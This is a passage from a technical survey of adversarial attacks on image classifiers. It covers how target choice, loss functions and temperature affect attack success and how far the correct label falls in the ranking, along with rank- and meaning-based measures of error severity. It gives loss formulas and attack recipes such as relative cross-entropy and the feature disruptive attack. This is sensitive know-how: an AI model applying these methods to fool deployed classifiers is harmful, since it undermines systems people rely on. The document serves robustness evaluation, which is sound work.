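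Hard targets reduce the success of weaker attacks much more than that of stronger ones. On ImageNet, FGSM found a wrong label for every image in the easiest case, but it reached a random target on only 2% of images and the hardest target on none, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use any ε. The iterated version reached these two targets on 99% and 98% of images. The choice of loss also matters more for harder targets. On digits, a loss based on the margin between probabilities succeeded on 80% of images for the easiest target, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest, while one based on the margin between logits succeeded every time. Testing attacks only on easy targets could miss most of these differences.

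Carlini and Wagner's protocol sorts targets by how hard they were to reach, not by starting rank. Their ImageNet results make this distinction unclear, because the outer columns are headed "untargeted" and "least likely" but the figures are described as the extremes of 100 random targets. Which target is hardest can also depend on the image's original class. For example, turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few L2 attacks on digits that left a visible change.

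### Aiming at the least-likely class

Researchers began to select targets by rank because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced dull errors, such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted "more interesting mistakes", like a dog labelled as an aeroplane. They targeted the class with the lowest probability on the unaltered image, since a well-trained classifier usually gives its lowest score to something very unlike the object. Their attack uses the same step size and number of iterations as I-FGSM, but it replaces the correct label with the least-likely class and changes the plus sign in the update step to a minus. The attacker picks the target before the first step and keeps it throughout.

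The supposedly harder goal did more damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives the top-1 accuracy of an undefended Inception v3, which was 78.3% on unaltered images:

| L∞ budget | Iterated untargeted attack | Iterated least-likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

These figures count any wrong label as an error, so they don't measure how often the least-likely class itself reached first place. They do show that on about a quarter of all images, the untargeted attack at 16/255 missed a perturbation that fools the network. The least-likely attack found one within the same budget, so a perfect untargeted search would have found one too.

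A single step towards the least-likely class also often displaced the correct label, leaving accuracy at 27% to 31% across the same budgets. It probably put that class first far less often, since FGSM rarely produced the target labels in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

By 2019 other researchers had adopted the least-likely target for the same reason. One drawback, which Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) point out in *FDA*, is that the original label can keep a comparatively high probability while a very different class takes first place.

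### Label leaking

A target chosen by rank has another advantage, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio discovered by accident in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on FGSM images and then tested it with FGSM, and it was much more accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label in one simple, predictable step, so a network that has seen enough of these images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called this label leaking. They define an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the correct label, but misclassifies the version made without it.

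The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio advised against evaluating a defence with FGSM in its original form. Their simplest fix is to replace the correct label with the network's top prediction, which adds no new information. Targeting the least-likely class or a random one also works.

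Their main defended network, trained on one-step least-likely attacks, showed no such reversal. It scored 77.6% on unaltered images and between 73.5% and 74.5% under the attack used in training. However, it didn't resist iterated attacks. Ten steps towards the least-likely class, with a budget of 8/255, cut its accuracy to 3.0%, hardly better than the undefended network's 1.8%.

Label leaking is easy to overlook on simpler images. An older digit classifier, when re-examined, leaked at most 79 labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

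### Are the lowest-ranked classes the hardest to force?

Two papers co-written by Tianfu Wu tested whether classes at the bottom of the ranking are the hardest to lift to the top, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), Zhang and Wu concluded that the lowest-scoring classes are harder targets. Paniagua and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these classes are no harder than random ones, a result they called counterintuitive.

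Much of the conflict comes from what each paper compared. Zhang and Wu set the five lowest-scoring classes against the five highest-scoring wrong classes, not against random ones. They tested this only on ResNet-50 and with ordered attacks, which put all five targets first in a set order. But they also ran the same attacks on random targets in a separate experiment, so the missing comparison is possible. With their larger search, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 perturbations were

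| Attack loss | Five highest-ranked wrong classes | Five random classes | Five lowest-ranked classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Carlini–Wagner | 0.75 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial distillation | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.47 |

The lowest-ranked classes needed two to three times the perturbation of the highest-ranked ones, but only 4% to 9% more than randomly chosen classes. These results agree fairly well with the later paper.

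Paniagua and colleagues also tested single targets, comparing the least-likely class with random targets for two attacks, QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK, on four ImageNet networks with 30 or 60 iterations. Judged by success rate, the least-likely class was no harder to target, since the rates never differed by more than about 1.5 percentage points. But it needed a larger L2 perturbation in all sixteen comparisons, by 9% to 21%. For RisingAttacK on ResNet-50 with 60 iterations, the perturbation rose from 0.61 for random targets to 0.74 for the least-likely class. (The published tables appear to have the L1 and L2 headings swapped, since an L1 norm can't be smaller than the L2 norm of the same perturbation.)

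A rough calculation suggests why the least-likely class needs only a modestly larger perturbation than a random target. Logits sum to nearly zero, so a typical class on ImageNet has a logit near 0. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the correct label has a logit of 15 and the least-likely class has −3. A random target then has a gap of about 15 to close, and the least-likely class has a gap of 18, which is 20% more. A runner-up at 12 has a gap of only 3. If the logits respond roughly linearly to the pixels, the perturbation grows in proportion to the gap. On digits and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly between the original image and the attacked one. On this account, starting rank matters a great deal near the top of the ranking but very little in the middle and bottom.

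The success rates are less tidy when the attacker has several targets and little computing time:

| Attack | Network | Targets | Iterations | Success, random targets | Success, lowest-ranked targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Carlini–Wagner | ResNet-50 | 5 | 9 × 30 | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial distillation | ResNet-50 | 5 | 9 × 30 | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| QuadAttacK | ResNet-50 | 10 | 30 | 84.6% | 76.7% |
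| RisingAttacK | ResNet-50 | 10 | 30 | 80.6% | 65.9% |
| RisingAttacK | ResNet-50 | 10 | 60 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| RisingAttacK | DenseNet-121 | 10 | 30 | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| RisingAttacK | DenseNet-121 | 30 | 60 | 40.7% | 85.2% |

(In the first two rows, "9 × 30" means 30 iterations for each of nine values of the constant that balances the loss against the perturbation's size.)

Limited computing time explains a good part of the pattern, because low-ranked targets look harder than they are when an attack runs out of iterations before reaching them. On ResNet-50, the lowest-ranked targets were clearly harder for all four attacks when iterations were few. Doubling the iterations shrank RisingAttacK's gap from 15 percentage points to 1, and Zhang and Wu's gaps disappeared with 1,000 iterations per constant.

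The network also matters, since DenseNet-121 showed almost no gap with ten targets and 30 iterations. The attack method seems to matter less. On a given network, the same kind of target was usually harder for both QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK, though weaker attacks tended to lose more.

The last row is an exception, because the lowest-ranked targets were much easier there. RisingAttacK also did better on the 30 lowest-ranked classes with both transformer networks, ViT-B and DeiT-B, but worse with ResNet-50. A random list of 30 may be harder because it mixes unrelated classes. The list used for the redshank photograph had "dowitcher" in seventh place, right after "African chameleon", so the attack had to lift "dowitcher" into the top ten while pushing "redshank", a similar wading bird, out of the top 30. A list taken from the bottom of the ranking is unlikely to contain a look-alike of the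 correct label.

Zhang and Wu also chose targets by similarity of meaning instead of rank. They compared class names using word vectors, which place words with related meanings close together. In ordinary single-target attacks on ResNet-50 with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the average L2 perturbation was 0.48 for the five classes most similar to the correct label and 0.54 for the five least similar. The shorter search again exaggerated the difference, with averages of 0.89 and 1.51.

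### Trying several targets to find one error

Targeted attacks also help evaluators who don't care which wrong label wins. An untargeted attack on the margin loss pushes toward whichever wrong class is currently closest to the correct one, but it may be unable to bring that class into first place. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a classifier with three classes and a single input value. The redshank's logits can illustrate the same problem.

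Let the attacker shift one value, δ, anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose that

- turnstone's logit minus redshank's = −1 + 0.9δ
- dowitcher's logit minus redshank's = −2 − 2.1δ

At δ = 0, these gaps are 1 and 2, as before. Turnstone is the runner-up, so an untargeted attack that starts from the unaltered image increases δ. At δ = 1 it reaches the limit of its budget, with turnstone still 0.1 behind. An attack targeting dowitcher would decrease δ instead, and at δ = −1 dowitcher would be 0.1 ahead.

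Random restarts find the error only by chance. A random start leads toward the error only when δ is below −1/3, where dowitcher is the closer rival. This happens one time in three, so two restarts find the error with probability 5/9. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always find it.

Gowal and colleagues turned this into an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart of PGD picks a different wrong class t and maximises

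logit t − logit y

where y is the correct label. This is easier to satisfy than Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss, because t has to beat only the correct label and not every other class. If a third class ends up first, the run still counts as a success.

For a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the most damaging perturbation if it runs once for each wrong class. They also generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. Where an error was possible, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one of the two wrong classes could overtake the correct label. This makes ordinary PGD less reliable for testing good defences, which leave few wrong classes within reach.

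Adversarially trained deep networks are often nearly linear around a given image. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD 180 restarts and MultiTargeted 20 restarts for each of nine targets, so both attacks took the same number of steps. Mądry's defended network kept 44.51% accuracy under PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. A second network, trained with a method called TRADES, kept 53.70% and 53.07%. The differences are only about 50 or 60 images in a test set of 10,000, but further restarts of PGD found hardly any more errors. Weaker tests had overstated robustness by more. The public leaderboard for the TRADES network listed 56.53% accuracy.

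Running the attack once for every wrong class would take a lot of computation on ImageNet, so Gowal and colleagues also tested a version that targets only the classes with the highest logits after the correct label. With just two targets, it beat ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet networks they tested and on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. This fits the evidence that high-ranked classes usually need the least perturbation, which makes them sensible to try first. Trying more than one helps when the runner-up is not the nearest class.

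Changing the attack can also change which defence looks better. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than the same network without them. Under MultiTargeted, the two looked equally robust. The developers had trained both networks against random targeted attacks. Gowal and colleagues suspect that an attack could reach fewer wrong classes in the denoising network, the situation in which ordinary PGD is weakest.

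Ordinary PGD sometimes works better than MultiTargeted. With equal computation, PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry's digit network to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. That network behaves less linearly near its images, so restarting many times with one loss helped more than changing the target.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard package, includes the same precaution. Its targeted version of Auto-PGD tries the nine highest-ranked wrong classes for each image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, where this version could fail to find an adversarial example for an image whose only reachable wrong class starts at rank 50.

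An evaluator can vary the loss instead of the target. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss was reliable on every model, and that switching between losses within one PGD run strengthened the attack. On average, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by a further 1.39 points. These gains are of the same order as those from MultiTargeted, though the experiments used different models.

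## Where do the old and the new label stand in the ranking after an attack?

An evaluator has to compare the rankings before and after an attack to see how far the old label fell and how close the new one was to first place beforehand, because the success rate doesn't measure either.

### Measures based on ranks

Ganeshan and colleagues proposed two measures of how an attack moves labels in the ranking. The old label's new rank is the rank after the attack of the label that was originally first, and it shows how far the original prediction fell. The new label's old rank is the original rank of the label that is first after the attack, and it shows how far the replacement climbed. They average both measures only over images whose top label changed, for which each rank is at least 2.

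Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, extended the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Their fooling rate at rank k is the share of images whose old label is no longer among the top k. It equals the ordinary fooling rate at k = 1 and never rises as k grows.

The four outcomes for the redshank photograph give these values:

| Outcome | New label | Old label's new rank | New label's old rank | Old label out of the first 3? |
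|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | turnstone | 2 | 2 | no |
| Mask first | mask | 2 | 5 | no |
| Redshank last | turnstone | 5 | 2 | yes |
| Chosen three | mask | 4 | 5 | yes |

The ranks of the old and new labels can change independently. "Mask first" promotes the least-likely class but leaves redshank in second place, while "redshank last" moves redshank to last place without promoting the least-likely class. If one attack produced these outcomes on four images, its fooling rate would be 100% at k = 1, 50% at k = 2 and k = 3, and 25% at k = 4.

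### Three standard attacks compared

Ganeshan and colleagues used these measures in 2019 to compare three versions of PGD on ImageNet photographs. Each version had an L∞ budget of 4/255 and took five steps of 1/255. Two were untargeted, with cross-entropy or the margin loss, and the third targeted the least-likely class. The results on ResNet-152 were

| Attack | Images with a changed label | New label's old rank (average) | Old label's new rank (average) |
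|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Margin loss, untargeted | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Least-likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |

The two untargeted attacks, cross-entropy and margin, have equal fooling rates, and the least-likely attack has the lowest. The margin attack usually promotes a near neighbour and leaves the old label fairly close to the top, so it has the lowest average on both rank measures. The trade-off is between the other two attacks. The least-likely attack promotes a much more distant class, but cross-entropy pushes the old label much further down. The order of the three attacks on each measure was the same for all five undefended networks in the comparison, though the gaps varied. On VGG-16, for example, the old label's new rank averaged 308 under cross-entropy and 218 under the least-likely attack.

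The gradients may explain this. As the old label's probability falls, untargeted cross-entropy pushes its logit down harder, while the least-likely attack pushes it down less. The margin loss with κ = 0 stops pushing it down once a wrong label's logit is as high.

The averages also put an upper limit on how often the least-likely attack reached its target. The target starts at rank 1,000, so each hit counts as 1,000 in the new label's average original rank, and each miss counts as at least 2. An average of 594 means that the target took first place on at most 59% of the images whose label changed. On a network defended with adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give an image and its attacked version similar logits, the attack changed the label on 51% of images with a budget of 8/255. The average there was only 20.6, so fewer than 2% of the new labels were the target.

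### What an average rank can hide

A few extreme images can dominate an average rank. If the old label falls to second place on 97.8% of images and to rank 900 on the rest, its average new rank is about 22, which is also the average for the margin attack on ResNet-152. The fooling rate at rank k avoids this problem because it measures how many images pass each threshold.

Mopuri and colleagues computed it for k up to 100 on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and four networks. Most attacks had an L∞ budget of about 10/255. DeepFool never pushed the old label below third place and almost always swapped the top two labels, as one would expect from an attack that stops just past a decision boundary.

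Mopuri and colleagues compared the attacks by the area under each curve, which is larger when the old label falls further. On ResNet-152 it was 0.71 for PGD, 0.43 for the iterated least-likely attack, 0.19 for FGSM and 0.02 for both DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The low score for Carlini–Wagner depends partly on its settings. Mopuri and colleagues chose a version with perturbations similar in size to those of the other attacks, and found that its results varied a good deal with the optimiser's learning rate.

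Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, give top-1 and top-5 accuracy for several attacks on ResNet-50. SparseFool, a variant of DeepFool that changes only a few pixels, shows how far the two can diverge:

| Attack | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| SparseFool | 9.7% | 89.9% |
| DeepFool | 11.5% | 69.3% |
| I-FGSM, untargeted | 8.2% | 48.2% |
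| I-FGSM, least-likely class | 0.1% | 1.0% |

SparseFool ruined top-1 accuracy and barely touched top-5 accuracy.

In the row for untargeted I-FGSM, accuracy was 8.2% even though the attack changed the label on every image. The test set included photographs that the network had misclassified before the attack, and on some of these the new label happened to be the correct one. The old label matches the correct label on every image only if the evaluator leaves out the misclassified photographs, as Mopuri and colleagues did.

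In this table, the least-likely attack removes the correct label from the top five far more reliably than untargeted I-FGSM does. Measured by average rank, however, cross-entropy pushed the old label further down. The experiments used different networks and settings, but both results could hold even for the same images. If cross-entropy leaves the old label at rank 3 on half the images and sends it to rank 491 on the other half, the average rank is 247, but the label is still in the top five on half the images. An attack that leaves the label at rank 90 on every image has an average of only 90 but always removes it from the top five, so which attack does more damage depends on how many labels the user sees.

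The DeepFool results are harder to reconcile. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that DeepFool pushed the old label out of the top five on 35% of images, but in the tests by Mopuri and colleagues the old label never fell below third place. A likely cause is a difference in implementation, such as longer steps between checks of the label.

### Scores borrowed from search engines

Brama and colleagues adapted two measures from information retrieval, where an error near the top of a list of results matters more than one near the bottom. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the attacked ranking with the ranking of the unaltered image. Each class first gets a relevance, in three steps:

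- rescale the unaltered image's logits so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0
- set the relevance to 0 for every class with a probability below 1%
- divide the remaining values by their sum

The gain of the first k places is then

DCG = sum over places i from 1 to k of (2^(relevance of the class at place i) − 1) / log(1 + i)

The logarithm reduces the credit for classes further down the ranking. The NDCG is this sum divided by the same sum for the unaltered ranking, so an unaltered image scores 1 and more damaging attacks give lower scores.

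For the redshank photograph, the relevances are 0.385 for redshank, 0.308 for turnstone, 0.231 for dowitcher, 0.077 for crane and 0 for mask. If only first place counts, an attack that puts turnstone there scores (2^0.308 − 1) / (2^0.385 − 1), or about 0.78, and one that puts mask there scores 0. This version of the score is a graded measure of where the new label ranked before the attack. It ignores where redshank ended up, so "swap" and "redshank last" get the same score.

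The other measure covers that. An ordinary reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the old label's new rank, which is 1/2 for "swap" and 1/5 for "redshank last". Brama and colleagues also take account of the label's probability p after the attack. If the label's new rank is R, their defence reciprocal rank is

DRR = (1 + p) / (R + 1)

and it is 0 if the label has left the top five. In the swap, redshank keeps a probability of 0.398 at rank 2, which gives 1.398 / 3 = 0.47. The formula ensures that a label in second place never outscores one in first place, however confident the classifier is.

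Brama and colleagues tested two targeted and three untargeted attacks on VGG19, with about 550 images for each. They kept only the successful attacks, so top-1 accuracy was zero for all five, but NDCG differed between them. The untargeted attacks mainly disrupted the top rank, and their NDCG scores levelled off at around 0.7 further down the top ten. The targeted attacks lowered the scores throughout the top ten. Top-5 accuracy also differed between the attacks, but for the weak ones it was almost the same as with no attack.

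The new measures added much less information about defences. Against untargeted attacks, adversarial training and rounding the pixel values to fewer levels each restored more than half of the correct labels, while randomly switching off parts of the network restored only about 20%. Top-1 accuracy already showed this difference, and NDCG and DRR put the defences in the same broad order. DRR also showed that a defence can restore the correct label but with less confidence than before.

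### Distance in meaning and in appearance

NDCG and the new label's old rank both use the ranking before the attack to measure how serious an error is. Brama and colleagues defend this choice because similarity depends on the photograph. A photograph of a poodle in front of flowers may well resemble some plant classes, which a fixed table of word meanings would miss. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, consider this dependence a defect. A stray object in the background can move a class up the ranking, and each network ranks the classes differently, so the results are hard to compare or explain. They prefer distances between classes that stay fixed for all images.

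Mopuri and colleagues had already measured the distance between labels in two fixed ways. To compare meaning, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of broader and narrower categories. Two labels are close if their nearest shared category is narrow. To compare appearance, they used the weights that the network's last layer uses for each class. They counted a changed label as a serious error only if its similarity to the old one fell below a threshold. About 95% of class pairs are below that threshold.

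Labels that are far apart in WordNet are sometimes close in the classifier's ranking. For example, DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which has a similar bumpy surface. Jackfruit was the runner-up on the unaltered image, so this was the smallest possible error by rank. Labels can also be close in the ranking because their objects appear together. The network confused eggnog with a mixing bowl because photographs of eggnog usually include a bowl.

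The attacks also rank differently on these measures than on fooling rate. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did the least semantic damage despite their high fooling rates. Universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to every photograph, did more semantic damage than attacks computed for each image. They tend to make the classifier give many different photographs the same few labels. After one such attack, GoogLeNet's labels covered only 17% of the classes.

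The order of the networks also changed, as ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four but the most visual confusion. The visual comparison is less certain because each network's own weights define what counts as similar, although Mopuri and colleagues found that the four networks largely agreed on this.

In a newer comparison, Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested three ImageNet networks. They used language models and WordNet to pick the wrong classes closest to and furthest from the correct one in meaning, then targeted each with five attacks. PGD reached both kinds of target on 99% to 100% of images, so its success rate didn't distinguish them. To measure severity, they ranked the classes by how similar their weights were to those of the correct class and scaled the distance from 0 to 1. Averaged over all attacks, the score was 0.12 to 0.22 for the closest targets, depending on how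 they chose them, and 0.29 to 0.31 for the furthest.

The highest score for any combination of attack and network was 0.57. A randomly chosen class would score about 0.5, so the classes furthest away according to language models were apparently not much further than average for the networks.

### Should one dog breed in place of another count as a success?

Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 12% of which are dogs, into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles. They then checked whether attacks on ResNet-50 moved the label to a different group. Untargeted I-FGSM changed the label on 100% of images but the group on only 40.5%. DeepFool changed the label on 98.3% and the group on 35.8%. Of 390 dog photographs, I-FGSM changed the labels of 336 (86%) to another breed. If the new labels had been random, about 13% would have stayed among the dogs.

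Mopuri and colleagues argue that counting such errors in full makes classifiers look cruder than they are, which could mislead policymakers. Brama and colleagues give the example of a weapons scanner, which still does its job if it mistakes one type of shotgun for another, but not if it reports an animal. They warn that a defence tested only against attacks that swap similar labels may fail against one that hides the weapon altogether.

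*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the new label falls outside a broader WordNet category that contains the original label. For example, if the category were "wading bird", changing the label from "redshank" to "turnstone" would not count as a success, but changing it to "mask" would.

There are good reasons to count a change to a similar label as a successful attack too. Mopuri and colleagues accept that a robust classifier should not change its answer when the image has hardly changed. Closeness in WordNet is also a poor guide to harm. The green mamba is highly venomous and ImageNet's green snake is harmless, so confusing the two could matter far more than calling the snake a baseball. The harm depends on the application, and a general-purpose hierarchy like WordNet doesn't record it.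 It seems better to keep the ordinary success rate and report the severity of the errors next to it.

A low rate of serious errors may also reflect the attack's goal more than the classifier. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label, and the easiest one to reach is often similar to the original. When Shamsabadi and colleagues used I-FGSM to target the least-likely class, the new label fell in a different group from the original on 96.9% of images. Their own attack, which lowers the logits of every class in the original group, raised this to 100% but used larger perturbations.

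Measurements on an image-text model support the same conclusion. CLIP, released in 2021, can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a redshank", and ranking the classes by similarity. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* that, without a defence, a budget of only 1/255 cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 59.1% to 1.5% under PGD and to zero under AutoAttack.

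They also tested an adversarially trained version of CLIP on the original classes and broader categories. The table gives its average accuracy over 15 datasets under AutoAttack, again with a budget of 1/255.

| Goal of the attack | Accuracy on original classes | Accuracy on broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Change the original class | 37.6% | 55.3% |
| Change the broader category | 46.6% | 47.2% |

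An attack on the original classes lowered accuracy on those classes by 15.0 percentage points and on the broader categories by only 6.5. The smaller drop understates how vulnerable the broader categories are, because an attack aimed directly at them lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. Dong and colleagues then trained a model against attacks on several levels of the hierarchy at once, which raised accuracy under the direct attack on broader categories from 47.2% to 57.1%. An evaluator who doesn't want to count confusion within a group of similar labels as an error should therefore test with an attack that tries to push the prediction outside the group.

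## How can an attack push the correct label far down the ranking?

Once a wrong label ranks first, an attack can use the rest of its perturbation budget to push the correct label further down. How far the label falls depends largely on the loss. Attacks that use the margin loss or cross-entropy use much of the perturbation to raise one or a few wrong classes, while attacks that use other losses mainly lower the correct label.

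### Which logits each loss moves

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a three-class classifier. Class A is the correct label, with a logit of 1. B is the runner-up with 0.2, and C is the least likely class with −1.2. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07.

An attacker can change only the pixels, but the pixel gradient depends on the logit gradient through the chain rule. We can therefore analyze an attack as if it changed the logits directly, and use the logit gradient to see which classes a loss pushes up or down.

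Differentiating the logarithm of the summed exponentials in the cross-entropy formula with respect to a class's logit gives that class's probability. The term −logit A then subtracts 1 from the derivative for A only. The gradient is therefore 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.07 for C.

The other gradients follow in the same way:

- The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct label's logit, so its gradient is 1 for B, −1 for A and 0 for C.
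- The least-likely attack lowers the cross-entropy for C, which gives 1 − 0.07 for C and minus the probability for each of the others.
- Relative cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives every class 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and subtracts 1 for the correct label.

| Loss | A (correct label) | B (runner-up) | C (least-likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
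| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least-likely class | −0.64 | −0.29 | +0.93 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A positive number means the attack raises the logit. The margin loss raises only the runner-up, B. Cross-entropy raises both wrong classes, but it pushes B about four times as hard as C because the push on each wrong class equals that class's probability. The least-likely attack raises C and lowers both A and B. Only relative cross-entropy raises all wrong classes equally.

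### Relative cross-entropy

The new loss compares the correct label's cross-entropy with the average for all classes:

relative cross-entropy = cross-entropy for the correct label − average of the cross-entropies for all K classes

The logarithm is the same in every term, so it cancels out and leaves

relative cross-entropy = average logit − logit of the correct label

A real classifier's logits average nearly zero, so raising this loss amounts to lowering the correct label's logit, no matter which wrong classes' logits rise.

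This has a cost at the start of the attack. If the three logits could move freely, these are the distances they would have to travel, measured as the L2 length of the change:

| Loss | Distance until B overtakes A | Distance until A is last |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.57 | 3.11 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 0.65 | 1.80 |

The margin loss changes the label sooner, but relative cross-entropy pushes the correct label to the bottom of the ranking in little more than half the distance. Zhang and colleagues also found that relative cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy in the first few iterations on ResNet-50, especially on success rate.

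### How far the correct label falls

To compare the losses, Zhang and colleagues define the interest class rank, which is where the class the attacker cares about ranks after the attack. In an untargeted attack, that class is the correct label, so a higher number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the target class, and the best possible result is 1. The measure is nearly the same as the old label's new rank, but it uses the correct label even on images the classifier had already misclassified. The rank on each image also shows whether the attack succeeded at any given k.

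The attacks on ResNet-50 used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255. The success rate was 100% for every loss in the table except cross-entropy towards the least-likely class, which reached 99.2%.

| Loss | Correct label's average rank after the attack | New label's old rank (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 391 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 160 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least-likely class | 491 | 889 |
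| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 571 |
| Relative cross-entropy towards the least-likely class | 687 | 996 |

An average of 1,000 means the correct label came last on every photograph. Relative cross-entropy still produced that average when the budget was only 4/255, while the averages for the margin loss and cross-entropy dropped to 277 and 629. On DenseNet-121 with the larger budget, the averages were 637 for the margin loss, 852 for cross-entropy and 1,000 for relative cross-entropy. The three losses kept this order on networks the attacker had not seen, though the correct label fell much less far.

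The labels that relative cross-entropy moved to first place had ranked 571st on average before the attack. A wrong class picked at random would average 501st, so the new label seems close to arbitrary, as expected from a loss that doesn't favor any particular wrong class. The logits of attacked images on two networks also fit this explanation. The highest logit averaged about 10 under relative cross-entropy and between 15 and 24 under the other two untargeted losses, which do more to raise the logit of one wrong class.

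The margin loss did much better here than in the 2019 comparison by Ganeshan and colleagues, where it left the old label at an average rank of 22 on ResNet-152. The perturbation budget can't fully explain the difference, because the average rank was still in the hundreds at 4/255. The 2019 version stopped pushing once a wrong label's score had caught up with the old label's. The 2022 version had no such stopping point and took more and larger steps.

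A label at the bottom of the ranking also survives changes to the image better. Zhang and colleagues doubled the brightness of the attacked photographs, doubled their contrast, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Loss | Unchanged | Brightness doubled | Contrast doubled | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 390 | 216 | 185 | 33 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 489 | 460 | 71 |
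| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 898 | 877 | 201 |

Noise undid most of the damage in each case, but with relative cross-entropy the correct label still ranked around 200th on average, well outside any list a user would see.

### Temperature connects the losses

The margin loss and relative cross-entropy look unrelated to each other, but both are limiting cases of cross-entropy. The link is the temperature T, a number by which the attacker divides all logits before applying softmax. The gradient then becomes

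(1/T) × (probability at temperature T − 1 for the correct label, or − 0 for any other class)

The factor 1/T doesn't change the sign of the pixel gradient, so temperature affects an attack that uses only that sign through how it spreads the probabilities. At a very high temperature, the scaled logits are almost equal, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K, and the gradient is that of relative cross-entropy. At a very low temperature, the highest wrong class gets nearly all of the wrong classes' combined probability. The attack then raises that class and lowers the correct label by equal amounts, as the margin loss does.

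The middle column below gives B's share of the upward push in the three-class example. The last column gives the ranks that Zhang and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

| Temperature | B's share of the upward push | Correct label's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 99.6% | 394 |
| 1/2 | 94% | 492 |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 80% | 753 |
| 2 | 67% | 947 |
| 4 | 59% | 988 |
| 8 | 54% | 999.6 |

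An attacker who already has a cross-entropy attack can therefore get almost the full effect of relative cross-entropy by dividing the logits by 8.

The low end of the scale is less tidy. At a temperature of 1/100, the average rank was only 77, although the theory predicts something close to the margin loss's 391. Dividing by 1/100 multiplies the logits by 100, so the computer may have rounded the gradient to zero on many images, the same failure that Croce and Hein found in a published defence. (The temperature comparison also lists the margin loss itself at 56, which conflicts with the 390 and 391 given elsewhere in the paper.)

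### Feature disruption

If an attack puts the correct label in last place, anyone who knows that the attacker used relative cross-entropy on ResNet-50 can find the label there. The network therefore still extracts enough information from the photograph to single out the correct class among 1,000.

In 2019, Ganeshan and colleagues looked for such leftover information in the layers before the output. They used feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of features. The reconstruction from a photograph attacked with PGD was very similar to the one from the unaltered photograph, even though the label had changed.

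Their own attack, the feature disruptive attack (FDA), ignores the labels and tries to corrupt the features throughout the network. It works as follows:

- Run the unaltered image through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on.
- At each position in a layer, compute the average activation over all channels (the separate feature maps that the layer produces).
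- Assume that activations above this average support the current prediction and that those below it do not.
- Change the image to weaken the first group and strengthen the second, within the perturbation budget.

For each layer, the attack increases

log(L2 norm of the activations that were below average) − log(L2 norm of the activations that were above average)

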